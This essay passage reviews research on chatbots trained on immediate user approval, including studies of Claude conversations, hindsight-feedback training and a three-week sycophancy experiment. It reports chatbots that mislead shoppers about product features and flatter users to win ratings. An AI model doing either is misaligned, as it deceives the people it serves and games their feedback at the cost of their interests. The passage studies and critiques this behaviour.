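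Real conversations offer some evidence that people approve of answers that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which the person handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

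In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages written by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it did not reliably discourage the risky ones.

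These findings fit the worry about immediate approval, but they mostly concern potential harm. Sharma and colleagues could read only single conversations, so they usually couldn't see what people did next. The higher approval might also have come from something else about those conversations, such as their subject. People who press the thumbs-up button may differ from those who don't.

### Asking for feedback in hindsight

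If people have trouble forecasting the consequences of an answer, one remedy is to collect their ratings after the consequences arrive. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a version that doesn't require waiting. Their argument depends on the difference between two quantities:

foresight value = average benefit over the outcomes the user expects after the conversation

hindsight value = average benefit over the outcomes predicted by a model that has not read the conversation

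A chatbot can raise the foresight value of a choice, which is the value the user expects from it, by making the user too optimistic. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a model is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot convinces the shopper that a model has a 90% chance of having 8K, when the true chance is 20%. The purchase then has a foresight value of 0.8 but a true expected value of −0.6. An honest answer would have led the shopper to buy nothing. Immediate feedback therefore favors exaggeration over honesty, while feedback based on the outcome does the reverse.

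In the training procedure, a simulated shopper asks a chatbot about three products and chooses one or none. A language model then simulates what happens next, for example by revealing that the television isn't 8K. A simulated judge compares two such episodes after seeing their outcomes and chooses the better service. The standard version differs only in that the judge chooses before learning the outcomes. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of task.

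With immediate feedback, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their choices fell below zero. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from one of the two chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
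| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found almost no difference, though their later ratings differed clearly. The hindsight chatbot also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although it had trained only on shopping.

The people in this study waited only a few minutes for the outcome, which was a fact about a television that the researchers already knew. Applying the method to wellbeing would require a simulator that predicts how six months of conversations affect a person, and there is very little good data on that. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulator are tolerable because the chatbot's answers can't influence those mistakes, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for misleading people. But if the simulator always leaves out slow side effects, the hindsight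 ratings won't reflect them either.

The method also assumes that users' preferences stay fixed. A person whose values have gradually shifted might look back and approve of the advice that shifted them. And later ratings help only if the company acts on them.

### Alignment myopia and the evidence from weeks of use

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), researchers from Google Research and Google DeepMind, call the general worry "alignment myopia." In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, they argue that current training methods rely on the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them over time. They think this assumption is often wrong, because many benefits of a chatbot are immediate and easy to rate while the harms build up slowly.

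| Area of wellbeing | Immediate benefit | Possible later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Faster and easier work | Weaker skills and memory |
| Relationships | Advice and company | Less tolerance for friction with other people |
| Emotions | Comfort at any hour | Dependence on the chatbot |
| Identity and agency | Confidence and freedom to explore | Less trust in one's own judgment |

The paper reviews earlier research and reports no new measurements. Some of the studies it cites were long-term. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, for instance, AI at first made them more productive, but their expertise gradually eroded. Other studies found that carefully designed AI tutoring can help students learn, and that AI companions improved wellbeing among people who already had moderate social networks.

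The evidence that AI use can cause delayed harms is stronger than the evidence that training on immediate approval is responsible for them. A doctor might lose skills by handing work to any capable assistant, including one trained entirely on long-term outcomes. Denton and colleagues accept that training is not the only cause. The deactivation experiments similarly left open how much ranking contributed to the effects they measured.

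Not all training depends on approval. Companies now also train chatbots on examples written to follow explicit principles, though Sharma and colleagues report that human feedback still plays a central role. Denton and colleagues reply that these methods, too, generally judge single answers rather than months of conversation. They want companies to include longer-term measures in training, but acknowledge that such data are slow to collect and hard to trace to a particular model behavior. They also warn against repeating with chatbots what happened with feeds, where "long-term value" usually came to mean retention.

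Researchers can isolate the effect of a chatbot's behavior by changing only how it responds. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

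People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after each conversation than those who used the neutral one, and found it more helpful. Over the three weeks, however, they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt about as well understood by those people.

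In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that relied on immediate ratings or users' choices would therefore probably have picked the version that lowered satisfaction with other people.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a chatbot can please people immediately and harm them weeks later, but the harm is small and uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure social satisfaction but classed it as an exploratory outcome. If the four groups were equal in size, a single survey could reliably detect only effects of about 0.21 standard deviations or more, so the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate. Three weeks is also too short to show whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear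 as the novelty wore off. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic by instructing it to agree with people, so the experiment tests whether flattery causes delayed harm, not whether training on approval produces flattery.
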